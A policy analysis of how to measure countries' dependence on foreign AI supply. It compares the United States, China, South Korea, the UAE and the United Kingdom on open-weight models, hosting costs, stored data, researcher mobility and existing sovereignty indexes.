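The newsletter Interconnects offers an explanation for why users keep paying for closed models while the measured gap between open and closed models stays small. Once an open model can do a task, that task becomes very cheap, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A country that relied on open models could do the cheap tasks but would have to wait for the newest ones, and an average score doesn't separate the two kinds of task.

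### Are open weights a dependable fallback?

A country that downloads a model's open weights has a copy that nobody can recall. It can also inspect the model, adapt it and choose who runs it. Chatham House argues that, for middle powers, relying on foreign open-source models is still a form of dependence but significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones.

Open models also seem good enough for most work. An investor told Axios that they will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. That is a guess, but it fits the evidence that most routine work doesn't need the newest model. The supply is also broad. In January, 43 of 50 national model projects had released their weights or promised to, according to Consensus Drift.

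The main objections concern access to newer models after a country has downloaded one. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Beijing could also restrict future Chinese models. If every supplier stopped releasing open models today, then in a year's time a country with Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the best closed models. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory has since returned to open weights, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Open models are therefore still being released, but the supply depends on a few companies that could change their minds.

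Licences can also limit use. Eleven of the 43 open national projects set conditions such as requiring attribution or banning commercial use, and projects that adapt a foreign base model generally keep its licence. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the usual definition of open-source AI, so a country could not easily rebuild one.

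Governments may also restrict foreign models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It accepted stricter requirements for models that a foreign adversary's companies control or operate remotely, but opposed them for public weights that American firms run themselves. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban and decided against it.

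A future ban could reach other countries through American cloud companies. If the Manchester hospital kept a Chinese model on an American cloud as its fallback, one order from Washington could take away both its usual assistant and the replacement. *Sovereign by necessity?* therefore recommends storing the weights at home, with enough computing capacity to run them, and regularly practising the switch. It also suggests using two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries.

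I think the case for open weights is strong for a service that already works well with today's open models, provided the country keeps its own copy and has its own machines to run it. The case is much weaker for work that needs the newest models, such as defending against attackers who have them.

### What it costs to serve a large model at home

If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model occupies 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But the model can only answer requests at a useful speed if its weights are in the accelerators' fast memory. An Nvidia H200 has about 140 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 H200s, and each conversation needs additional memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected accelerators.

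| Item for one system of 64 accelerators | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerators and their cluster, at $30,000–50,000 each | $2–3 million |
| The same system at the IEA's capital costs, which include the data centre | $3–6 million |
| Electricity for a year at full power and European industrial prices | About $80,000–120,000 |

The accelerator price comes from the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs three to five billion dollars. The electricity figure uses the same 1.3–1.8 kilowatts per accelerator as the calculation for a large data centre. Staff, repairs and a backup system would add to the total.

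A national health service needs many such systems. If one can serve 2,000 people at once and public services have 60,000 users at the busiest hour, the government would need 30 systems, costing roughly $60–180 million. The figure of 2,000 is only an illustration, because it depends heavily on how long the requests are and how quickly people expect an answer. But the result matches the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that domestic capacity for sensitive government work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent testing and the staff to run the models add tens of millions a year.

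Smaller models cost far less. A model with 70 billion parameters can fit on a single H200, so a hospital could run one in its own server room. A country doesn't need the largest model for every service and could save its big systems for work that requires them.

All these machines would probably contain American chips, so a government that waited for a dispute before buying them might need an export licence from the same country that had just cut off its access to the hosted model.

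### The four measures for five countries

The lag also gives a rough estimate of how long a country that lost access to a hosted model would wait for an open model to match it. In Raschka's data, major open-weight releases came about two to six months after the first closed model with the same score. Users would also need time to install and test the replacement, and would still trail countries with access to newer closed models.

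The supplier shares below are judgements about hosted models, since nobody publishes national figures.

| Country | Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | Best substitute | Time to loss | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Close to 0% foreign | Its own closed models, and Ergo among open-weight ones | Little foreign supply to lose | Little to replace |
| China | Mostly domestic | Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models | Little foreign supply to lose | Little to replace |
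| South Korea | United States: probably most use | Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, or A.X K1 for Korean | Minutes to days | About 2–6 months, longer for cybersecurity |
| UAE | United States: probably most use | Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, or the national Falcon and K2-Think models | Minutes to days | About 2–6 months, longer for cybersecurity |
| United Kingdom | United States: probably most use | Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo on public computers | Minutes to days | About 2–6 months, longer for cybersecurity |

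The United States also depends on foreign models, but to a lesser degree. If China stopped publishing weights, American firms that build on them would have to fall back on Ergo, which is about three months behind the leading Chinese model according to Raschka's figures.

If South Korea lost access to foreign models, it could partly replace them with its own. SK Telecom's team trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, from scratch in a project of about four months. Its weights are public under a licence that allows commercial use, so Korean hospitals and ministries can already test it.

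The UAE has more computing power but less freedom to choose. It accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for chips. If Washington extended those conditions to Chinese models, the UAE could lose both its strongest open-weight substitute and the usual base for K2-Think. It would still have Falcon and the American open-weight models it had already downloaded.

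The United Kingdom has no frontier developer of its own, because Google's parent company owns DeepMind. A group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. British public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in a year, so the government could probably run a large open model for its most important services.

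## How can dependence on data and on people be measured?

Trade statistics record little of a country's dependence on foreign data or people. A developer who downloads a billion foreign web pages pays nothing for them. When a researcher moves from Seoul to San Francisco, the move isn't recorded as an import, and the new employer's payments count as domestic wages. For data, researchers measure how much text exists in each language and how much storage a country buys from foreign firms. For people, they count authors, inventors and graduates, and how many of them move between countries.

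### Language coverage

Most language model developers start with the archive of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. English usually makes up nearly half of a monthly crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

A language's share of the archive predicts fairly well how models perform in it. *M-GATE* (2026) tested translation into 29 languages and compared the average score for each with the logarithm of its share. The correlation was 0.86, so the share accounts for about three quarters of the variation in scores. On this logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in share goes with roughly the same gain in score whether the initial share is large or small. German, Portuguese and French scored 0.87 to 0.89, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani scored about 0.3.

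Maltese scored around 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares. *M-GATE* attributes this to carefully prepared translations and long public investment, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. A government can therefore improve coverage without waiting for its citizens to write more web pages. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in longer exchanges in 30 languages and found that their competence in a language largely follows the amount of web text in it. It concludes that bringing the smallest languages up to the level of English would take more text than two of the largest public collections contain.

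A language's measured share of the web depends heavily on what researchers count. W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* (2026) finds English on 49.5% of the websites whose language it can identify. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20%, barely ahead of Chinese.

| Language | Share of all web pages | Share of pages on the million most visited sites |
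|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Chinese | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Korean | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Neither column describes what models learn from. Developers filter the web before training, and the filtered text has different proportions of each language. In FineWeb2, a public collection of text in languages other than English, Russian makes up 32.9% of the text in 30 major languages and Chinese 11.8%, according to *TokEval* (2026). Those figures count bytes, which favours Russian over languages in the Latin alphabet because a Cyrillic letter normally takes two bytes and a plain Latin one takes one. In the sample of whole documents that *TokEval* drew from FineWeb2 to train its own models, Russian's share of the 30 languages rose to 54.2% and Chinese fell to 3.9%.

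The mix of languages in the training data is not public for the most widely used closed models. OpenAI and Google do not disclose it, as *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) found when it tried to explain why one company's model produced more usable Hausa and Fongbe than the other's. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having models generate random text and identifying the language of each sample. It checked the method against Llama 2, one of the few models whose developer published the real proportions. The estimate is indirect, because later training can also change which language a model tends to produce.

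Language coverage is a better measure of the quality of a country's options than of its exposure to a cut-off. Britain benefits from a vast amount of English text that Americans wrote, and the US government could not take it back. South Korea has less text, mainly because fewer people write in Korean. That shortage is a good reason to fund Korean data, but it does not give foreign governments a way to make it worse.

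### Who can read stored data

Public text is a small part of the data a country cares about. Hospitals, tax offices and companies keep records that they would never publish, and many store them with foreign cloud providers.

Whether the US CLOUD Act reaches data that an American provider stores abroad depends on who controls the data. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* applies to anything in a provider's "possession, custody, or control". A French hospital's files in a Paris data centre fall under the law if an American company controls them. The French senator Olivia Richard (2025) explains in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* that investigators first need a warrant from an American judge, who must find reasonable grounds to think the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction.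 Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from such companies without a warrant. China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work at home and abroad, and India's data protection law gives the state access to data on broad grounds.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's consent. According to the French Senate's *Urgent Action Required to Avoid Going off the Rails*, Carniaux answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that." PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Microsoft also told the hearing that no such request had affected a European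 company in recent years and that its contracts keep European customers' data in Europe. The testimony is strong evidence of what the law permits, but not of how often American agencies use it. Storing the data in Europe doesn't remove the exposure, because the legal test is whether the company controls the data.

The same distinction undermines one of the easiest measures to collect, the number of data localisation rules, which require organisations to store data inside the country or restrict its transfer abroad. A country could have many of these rules and still store all its data with American companies. Stanford HAI counts 77 such rules in East Asia and the Pacific, 71 in sub-Saharan Africa, 66 in Europe and Central Asia and three in North America.

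France has made the most detailed attempt to measure the exposure. Cyrielle Chatelain, a member of parliament whose Green group requested a 2026 National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, sent questionnaires to government bodies. She asked for each application's supplier country and cost, who controlled its source code, how soon the body could replace it and how much harm its failure would do.

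| What the inquiry counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications whose failure could threaten public safety or lives | 69% from French suppliers |
| Applications whose failure could interrupt an essential public service | 83% from French suppliers |
| Cloud spending by France Travail, the employment agency | 83% on three American suppliers |
| Cloud spending by CNAF, the family benefits fund | Nearly 98% on American hosts |
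| Government bodies using some Microsoft software | All 16 listed |

The first two rows suggest that France is fairly independent, but many of those French applications run on American operating systems, databases and virtualisation software (which lets one machine do the work of several). The last row overstates dependence because it counts the Gendarmerie, France's military police force, as a Microsoft user although fewer than 2% of its workstations have Microsoft Office. Cloud spending can also exaggerate dependence, since French ministries still keep most of their data in their own data centres.

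The inquiry's category for applications that a ministry could replace only in one to three years comes close to measuring replacement time, but the Health Data Hub shows how inaccurate such estimates can be. France set up this platform for medical research data in 2019 and put it on Microsoft's cloud in what was meant to be a two-year arrangement. Documents given to the Senate inquiry suggested that a French host could have taken it on five to eight months later, at a higher cost. France chose a French host, Scaleway, only in 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026). The switch took seven years more because of weak incentives than technical difficulty, and a government that had lost access overnight would have moved faster. Security-certified hosting that is immune to foreign law costs 25–40% more than a provider's ordinary service, according to Richard.

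Time to loss is a poor measure of this kind of harm. If a foreign agency reads a country's health records, the hospitals keep working and may never find out, and no replacement supply can make the records secret again.

### Who collects, licenses and labels the data

The organisation that collects a dataset is often in a different country from the one that uses it. Common Crawl lists training sets built from its web archive. Google and Meta made several of them, the French research institute Inria helped make another, and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute made RefinedWeb to train its Falcon models. Falcon therefore depends partly on an American archive, but the institute already has a copy of the data it used.

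Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. To use that text, a developer usually needs the platform's permission, so the controlling jurisdiction is the state with authority over the platform. South Korea is in a better position here than its share of the web suggests, because much Korean writing is on domestic platforms such as Naver. Stricter rules on copying may not help smaller countries or their writers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* repeats a warning that higher barriers would mostly benefit large corporations, which can afford licences.

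Developers also pay people to label data. Labellers tag images, write example answers and rank a model's replies, and developers use this work to train the model. OpenAI, for example, used a contractor whose Kenyan staff labelled violent and abusive text to train a filter to recognise it. Nobody publishes each country's share of this work, and trade statistics combine it with other outsourced office services.

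Kenya gains little control from labelling data, because the client keeps the finished labels and can hire labellers elsewhere. When Meta bought nearly half of the labelling company Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale and relied on Scale's competitors. Specialised labellers are harder to replace. Only Korean-speaking doctors can judge whether a model has summarised a Korean patient's notes correctly, and most of them live in South Korea.

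### Why governments fund so few data projects

CNAS recorded 41 government-backed AI projects in the first half of 2026. About two of them (5%) were data projects, while 80% were infrastructure projects. Only one in five governments in the CNAS index backs a project with an explicit data component. South Korea and the United Kingdom are among the few with working programmes in compute, models and data.

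CNAS doesn't explain the gap, but its method accounts for some of it. When a government collects text to train a national model, the collection is part of a model project, and the index starts in 2023, after France and others had set up their national data platforms. The rest probably reflects how much harder national datasets are to build. A ministry can buy a data centre from one supplier and open it within a few years, but to build a national health dataset it has to persuade hundreds of hospitals to use the same formats, settle who may see the records and keep paying for corrections.

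Some governments may also see less need to measure their dependence on data, since they can copy so much of it for free. Common Crawl's archive for June 2026 holds 2.10 billion pages, or about 390 terabytes uncompressed, which would fit on 20 large hard drives. Nobody can take the archive back from a country that has downloaded it, and the copy costs a tiny fraction of the price of a data centre.

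Dependence on public text is milder than dependence on chips or hosted models because a country can copy the text. This helps only with data copied before the cut-off, and the copy gradually goes out of date. Copying works against a country when its data is secret, because a foreign government that has copied its records can keep them too.

### Counting researchers

People can't be copied, so measures of talent start with the stock, which is the number of skilled people in a country at one time. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index uses figures from the data company Zeki, which identifies leading AI authors and inventors outside China from their papers, datasets and models.

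| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net gain or loss over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +312 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | +62 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | about 12 | −21 |
| UAE | 3,090 | 28 | +31 |
| China | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last column is the net flow of researchers, the number who moved in minus the number who moved out. The index publishes it as a 12-month average, and each 2025 value is a whole number divided by 12, so the American value of 26.0 means about 312 people a year, or 0.14% of the American stock. The yearly gain peaked at about 3,900 in 2022. That is still less than 2% of today's stock, so a change in migration takes years to show up in the number of researchers.

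### Did moves to the United States fall by 89%?

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that AI scholars' moves to the United States have fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. Readers will naturally take this as an 89% fall in arrivals.

The underlying chapter supports a narrower claim. Its mobility section defines the measure as net flow and charts only that, so the 89% almost certainly describes the fall in the net gain. The chart doesn't give a value for 2017, but an 89% fall to 26 a month implies a starting point of about 236 a month.

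The net flow of researchers can fall by a much larger percentage than arrivals. For example, if 500 researchers a month arrived in 2017 and 264 left, the net gain would be 236. If arrivals then fell to 250 and departures to 224, the net gain would be 26, a drop of 89%, while arrivals would have fallen by half. Stanford HAI's chapter on policy plots arrivals and departures separately and shows both declining, but it doesn't print the values, so we can't calculate how far arrivals fell.

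Broader data shows a much smaller slowdown. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) found that cross-border moves fell 12% worldwide in 2025 among AI specialists and 19% among researchers. BCG counts every move in a far larger population, so its figures don't contradict a sharp drop in America's net gain. The United States still attracted more leading AI researchers than it lost in 2025, and more than any other country in the index, but its margin had become very thin.

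### Where researchers trained, and whether they stay

Net flow measures the movement of people but not how much a country relies on those who came earlier. Companies rarely publish the share of their laboratory staff born abroad, so researchers usually use the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for country of birth.

MacroPolo, a think tank, produced the best-known count by classifying researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among top researchers at American institutions, about 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so more than 60% had started their training abroad. The figure is four years old, and a first degree is an imperfect sign of origin, since some American graduates were born elsewhere.

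A stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who still live in a country some years after they finish. CSET found that about 77% of foreigners who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in early 2017. The Carnegie Endowment later traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. These results suggest that the recent slowdown has more to do with new arrivals than with established researchers leaving. But stay rates describe earlier graduates, and those who finished their doctorates in 2015 faced different visa rules and a weaker Chinese job market than graduates do now.

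The dependence is mutual. India had a net loss of about 203 leading researchers in 2025, the largest of any country in the index. The United States has long been the main destination for researchers leaving India, and Stanford HAI describes the two countries' flows as near mirror images. India paid for much of these researchers' education and then lost their work, and American laboratories came to rely on graduates they had not trained.

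A simple calculation gives the time to loss. Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers. Each year 10% leave or retire, and 600 domestic graduates and 400 immigrants replace them, so the total stays constant. If immigration stops, the number of researchers after t years is

6,000 + 4,000 × 0.9^t

After one year the country has 9,600 researchers, after five about 8,400, and eventually 6,000. The loss is gradual but hard to reverse, because a new student takes eight to ten years to get from a first degree to a doctorate. The people who leave first may be those with the best offers, in which case the headcount understates the damage.

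### What publications and profiles miss

The counts are least reliable for the people who matter most to frontier AI, because a researcher who joins a secretive laboratory and stops publishing can disappear from the data. Companies build most leading models but publish less of their best work than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, while its share of notable models grew.

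Location is also uncertain. In the index's publication data, the share of AI papers with no known country rose to 39.3% in 2024, probably because the database changed how it records authors. National shares fell partly as a result. The American share of papers dropped by three percentage points, while its share of citations hardly moved. The index also includes only publications in English and counts a paper once for each country among its authors' affiliations.

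South Korea received 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, the highest rate in the world and three times the American rate. Yet Zeki finds only about 12 leading Korean authors and inventors per 100,000 people, less than a fifth of the American rate. The more likely explanation is that Zeki's count misses many Korean inventors, for instance because they work for large companies and rarely publish in English, but Korean inventors may also each hold many patents.

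Zeki's data also covers a broad range of specialities, with healthcare and bioinformatics among the most common, so the American total of 220,520 is a poor measure of how many people could lead the training of a frontier model. The number who could is far smaller, and nobody publishes it. Because Zeki excludes China, the comparison also leaves out the other large AI workforce.

Online profiles cover people who don't publish, but they depend on what users choose to write and when they update it. Stanford HAI switched from internet addresses to self-reported locations for Chinese developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, because many use software that hides where they are. Profiles also rarely give nationality, which determines whose visa or exit rules apply.

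### When AI systems do some of the research

A count of researchers is a good measure of a country's capacity as long as output rises and falls with their number. AI systems that write code, run experiments and draft papers weaken that link.

A laboratory's 1,000 researchers might triple their output by using a foreign hosted model. If the supplier then withdrew the model, the laboratory would lose two thirds of its output even if no one left. No talent measure would change, because the dependence had moved from people to models and chips. Publication counts would also become less informative, since a paper would take less skilled labour to write.

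The effect can also help a country with few specialists. A ministry that can't hire an experienced engineer may be able to use a model for part of the job, including an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. It still needs someone who can decide what to build and recognise a wrong answer. A headcount of specialists is useful for now if we read it alongside the country's access to models and compute, but it will become a worse guide as AI systems take over more of the work.

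### The four measures for five countries

No state controls enough public web text to cut off any of these countries, provided that country has copied it. The first table therefore covers stored government and business data. Comparable national figures don't exist, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence above and on each country's cloud suppliers.

| Country | Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | Best substitute | Time to loss | Replacement time |
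|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Close to 0% foreign | Its own providers | Little foreign supply to lose | Little to replace |
| China | Mostly domestic | Its own providers | Little foreign supply to lose | Little to replace |
| South Korea | United States: part, alongside large domestic providers | Domestic clouds | Minutes for access, if it has no copy | Months to years |
| UAE | United States: probably most cloud storage | Servers that Emirati companies run themselves | Minutes for access, if it has no copy | Years |
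| United Kingdom | United States: probably most cloud storage | Government data centres and smaller British providers | Minutes for access, if it has no copy | Years |

A backup at home would protect the last three countries against losing access. It would not stop an American agency from reading the original.

The controlling jurisdiction is harder to define for people, because the host state can refuse a visa and the home state can sometimes stop its citizens from leaving. The supplier share here is the proportion of leading AI researchers who come from abroad.

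| Country | Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | Best substitute | Time to loss | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than half trained abroad at first, with China the largest source | Domestic graduates and recruits from other countries | Years, if arrivals stop | 8–10 years to train new researchers |
| China | Small | Its own graduates, and Chinese researchers returning from abroad | Little foreign supply to lose | Little to replace |
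| South Korea | Small, but its own researchers leave for other countries | Koreans working abroad | Years, through emigration | 8–10 years |
| UAE | Probably most are foreign citizens | Recruits from other countries, at high pay | Weeks to months in a crisis | Months to years |
| United Kingdom | Large, from many countries | Domestic graduates and other foreign recruits | Years | 8–10 years, or less with easier visas |

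In 2025 the UAE gained more researchers, relative to the size of its workforce, than any of the other three countries with data. It could also lose them fastest, because foreign staff with homes elsewhere can leave within days if a war reaches the Gulf, whereas most American and British researchers have settled where they work.

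## Do existing indexes of AI sovereignty measure dependence?

Most published indexes of AI sovereignty measure things related to dependence, such as government effort or industrial presence, rather than dependence itself. A country can therefore rank high and still be easy to cut off from the foreign chips, electricity, models, data or talent it relies on for AI.

### Counting government projects

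CNAS runs the broadest count of government effort. CNAS tracked a single project in January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Each project has to pass three tests, which CNAS sets out in its method:

- **Material support.** A government must back the project with a document, such as a law, contract or published strategy, and also with a contribution, such as money, land or computing time.
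- **Sovereign intent.** The project must explicitly aim to serve national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
- **Substance.** Public funding must reach $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. If a government doesn't publish the budget, the researchers judge the project's scale from its hardware, model size or reach.

CNAS set low funding minimums to avoid excluding poorer countries, so the projects in its index vary widely in size. A French supercomputer upgrade with 112 AMD chips and the Abu Dhabi cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia processors each count as one project. India has 11 projects, more than any other country, while 40% of the countries in the index have only one.

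CNAS also warns that funding figures may not be comparable, because countries use different accounting methods and periods. Announced projects may arrive late or never, private investment figures are often estimates, and the researchers may miss projects that nobody has described in English. These problems matter most for spending. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed investment, but CNAS says its totals combine early statements of intent with money that governments have already spent.

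Even a perfect count of projects would measure what governments are doing about dependence, not how dependent they are. CNAS attributes part of the boom to governments' worries about foreign models and clouds, so a very dependent country may well have more projects than a secure one. The American-run cloud in Abu Dhabi adds billions of dollars to the UAE's total, but the US government could refuse to license more chips for it. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, describes the same pattern in the Stanford study by Meinhardt and colleagues. Buyers of such systems gain control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology.

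The index's lists of project partners are more useful for measuring dependence than the number of projects. CNAS counts a company as a partner if the project critically depends on its technology, even without a formal partnership. More than three fifths of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies have a disclosed role in about half of infrastructure and model projects.

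The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. That could mean governments are relying less on foreign companies, or only that they are disclosing less. Spain's planned health supercomputer project, for example, lists only Spanish and European partners, but it will also have to buy chips and has not disclosed which ones.

### Counting positions in the supply chain

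Liu and Turobov of Cambridge's Bennett School count the positions each country holds in the supply chain. A country holds a position if its companies supply one of the chain's 137 elements or if that element is produced on its territory. Switzerland ranks ahead of Vietnam by company headquarters but behind it by territory. When the two counts are combined and overlaps counted once, Switzerland has nine or ten positions and Vietnam has four or five.

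Every position counts the same, so the Dutch monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines adds as much to the total as a position in an element that dozens of countries supply. The total therefore can't show whether a country holds a chokepoint or could manage without the elements it lacks.

Liu and Turobov also compared these positions with 117 policy documents. Four of the 137 elements accounted for about a third of the documents' references to elements: state subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data is hosted, and national datasets. A third of the elements never appeared in the documents. A government that measured its dependence by checking the inputs named in its own strategy would probably miss some important ones.

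### Rating autonomy and resilience

*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani and Brause, 2026), a report for the organisation Augur, comes closer to measuring dependence. It rates 12 countries and blocs on energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It separates autonomy, or control over AI capabilities, from resilience, the ability to maintain those capabilities through a shock. Resilience is close to what Keohane and Nye would call low vulnerability.

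Augur then sorts the countries into tiers, with the United States and China in the top tier as fully sovereign, although Mulani also writes that no nation can escape its reliance on ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers. The ratings leave out skilled people, an omission that matters most for the United States and the UAE. Augur's recommendations are for the US government and aim partly to make American technology packages more attractive to partner countries. It calls what these packages offer "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", because they give a country AI capability on terms that tie it to the provider.

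### Measuring digital dependence directly

The University of Bonn's Digital Dependence Index is the only one of these designed to measure dependence itself. Its indicators include reliance on foreign electronic components, communications equipment, software, operating systems and patents, according to the university's *Pinpointing Europe's Digital Dependencies* (2026). The older version concentrated on the G20 countries. The new version covers 51 countries, according to *Digital Dependence Index 2.0* from CASSIS, the university's centre for security studies.

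The index sorts countries into low, medium and high dependence. Europe's dependence is rising while the United States and China pull further ahead, according to *Europas digitale Abhängigkeit steigt* (2026), an October report from the German science news service idw.

The same University of Bonn researchers have shown that digital trade data can be misleading. The European Union appears to have a surplus in digital trade, but many American technology companies sell to Europe from Ireland. The researchers calculate that without these companies, the EU would have had a deficit of more than $350 billion for 2022 to 2024.

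The Bonn index covers digital technology in general, so it leaves out electricity and skilled people, and most of what it counts is unrelated to AI. Its indicators measure how much a country gets from abroad, but give little indication of how soon it could find a replacement. Two countries with the same foreign software would look equally dependent even if only one had tested an alternative.

### How the same countries fare

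| Country | CNAS | Augur |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not covered | Fully sovereign |
| China | Not covered | Fully sovereign |
| South Korea | Working programmes in infrastructure, models and data | Partially sovereign |
| UAE | With Japan, nearly two thirds of disclosed investment | Partially sovereign |
| United Kingdom | Working programmes in infrastructure, models and data | Beginning to reduce dependence |

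How the United Kingdom and the UAE rank against each other depends on what we count. The United Kingdom is ahead if we look for working programmes at every layer, and behind if we look at money or at Augur's tiers. Both indexes are right about what they cover, yet both countries get close to 100% of their advanced accelerators from suppliers that Washington can order to stop supplying them.

South Korea does well in both indexes. The earlier Bonn project reached a similar judgement, since CASSIS's *Measurement of Digital Dependence* lists a 2023 study by J. Prinsen with a title describing state direction as the country's recipe for success.

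Choosing different components can greatly change a ranking. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece about the outlet's own index, puts China first and the United States tenth. The piece describes the United States as dominant in frontier models and compute, but the index scores countries on how well they can turn AI into economic output and keep control of the infrastructure.

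### Averages and weakest links

An index that covers several layers also needs a rule for combining them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, propose a weighted sum. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), which describes how well AI systems reflect local languages and values. The sovereignty score is

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

The weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. With this rule, strength in data can make up for a missing supply of chips. Singh and Sengupta reduce the problem by making the model score depend partly on data and compute together:

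M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1

Here x is spending on models, a is how effectively that spending produces results, and θ is how much data and compute strengthen each other. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on data and 0.9 on norms, has no compute, and has spent enough on models to earn 0.3. The last term in the formula is zero, so M stays at 0.3. With equal weights, S is (0.9 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.53, so a country that could not run a single model would get more than half the maximum score.

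The compute score also rises with spending, whoever makes the chips. Singh and Sengupta count foreign exposure separately, as a drawback of openness that a government should accept until the extra risk outweighs the extra benefit. That suits their purpose of helping governments divide a budget. Each additional dollar spent on one area achieves less than the one before, so moving money to neglected areas makes sense. As a measure of dependence, though, the compute score would wrongly improve when the UAE bought American accelerators.

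Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring the shares of a country's AI computing power and of its frontier models that come from domestic sources. They compare AI with air forces, because a country that buys foreign aircraft still relies on a foreign supplier. By that logic, buying 100,000 American accelerators would lower a country's domestic share of computing power but raise the compute score that Singh and Sengupta use. Clancy and Naugle call their measure notional and have not yet calculated it for any country.

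The alternative to adding up the layer scores is a weakest-link rule, which gives a country the score of its worst layer. The argument for it is that AI needs every layer, so extra data can't replace missing chips.

To compare the rules, we can turn the earlier findings about the five countries into points. A country gets four points for a layer if it has little foreign supply to lose, and three if it could find a comparable supply within months. If replacement would take years, the country gets two points if domestic sources could meet a good part of its needs, one if they could meet a small part, and none if they could meet almost nothing.

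| Country | Chips and data centres | Energy | Models | Stored data | People | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| UAE | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |

China ranks first on the average because it is strong in four layers, but under the weakest-link rule the United States ranks first and China is tied with South Korea. China gets only one point for chips because Huawei's output is too small to keep up with the growth in world capacity.

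Suppose the UAE moved all its government and business data to Emirati companies. Its score for stored data would rise from 1 to 4 and its average from 1.6 to 2.2, moving it ahead of the United Kingdom. Its weakest-link score would stay at zero because the US government could still block its chip supply.

The average also depends on the weights, which are 20% for each layer here. If we raise the weight on chips and keep the other four equal to each other, the United States overtakes China once chips count for more than a third of the total. Nobody has a good way to show that the correct weight for chips is 20% rather than 40%.

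The weakest-link result is fragile too. The United States gets two points for chips because it has some advanced factories and is less exposed than China to a disruption in Taiwan. A stricter judge could give it one point, which would tie it with China.

### The same effect in Latin America

The five-country scores are rough judgements, but the rule for combining scores also matters in an index with published data. In *Curated Synthesis for ILIA AI Sovereignty Operationalization*, Aguayo scores 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries out of 100 in six areas, including compute, talent and regulation, and averages them with equal weights. The table adds each country's lowest area score and its rank by that score alone.

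| Country | Average | Rank by average | Lowest area score | Rank by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 63.8 | 1 | 37.2 (compute) | 2 |
| Brazil | 63.3 | 2 | 28.3 (talent) | 4 |
| Uruguay | 62.0 | 3 | 43.8 (models and innovation) | 1 |
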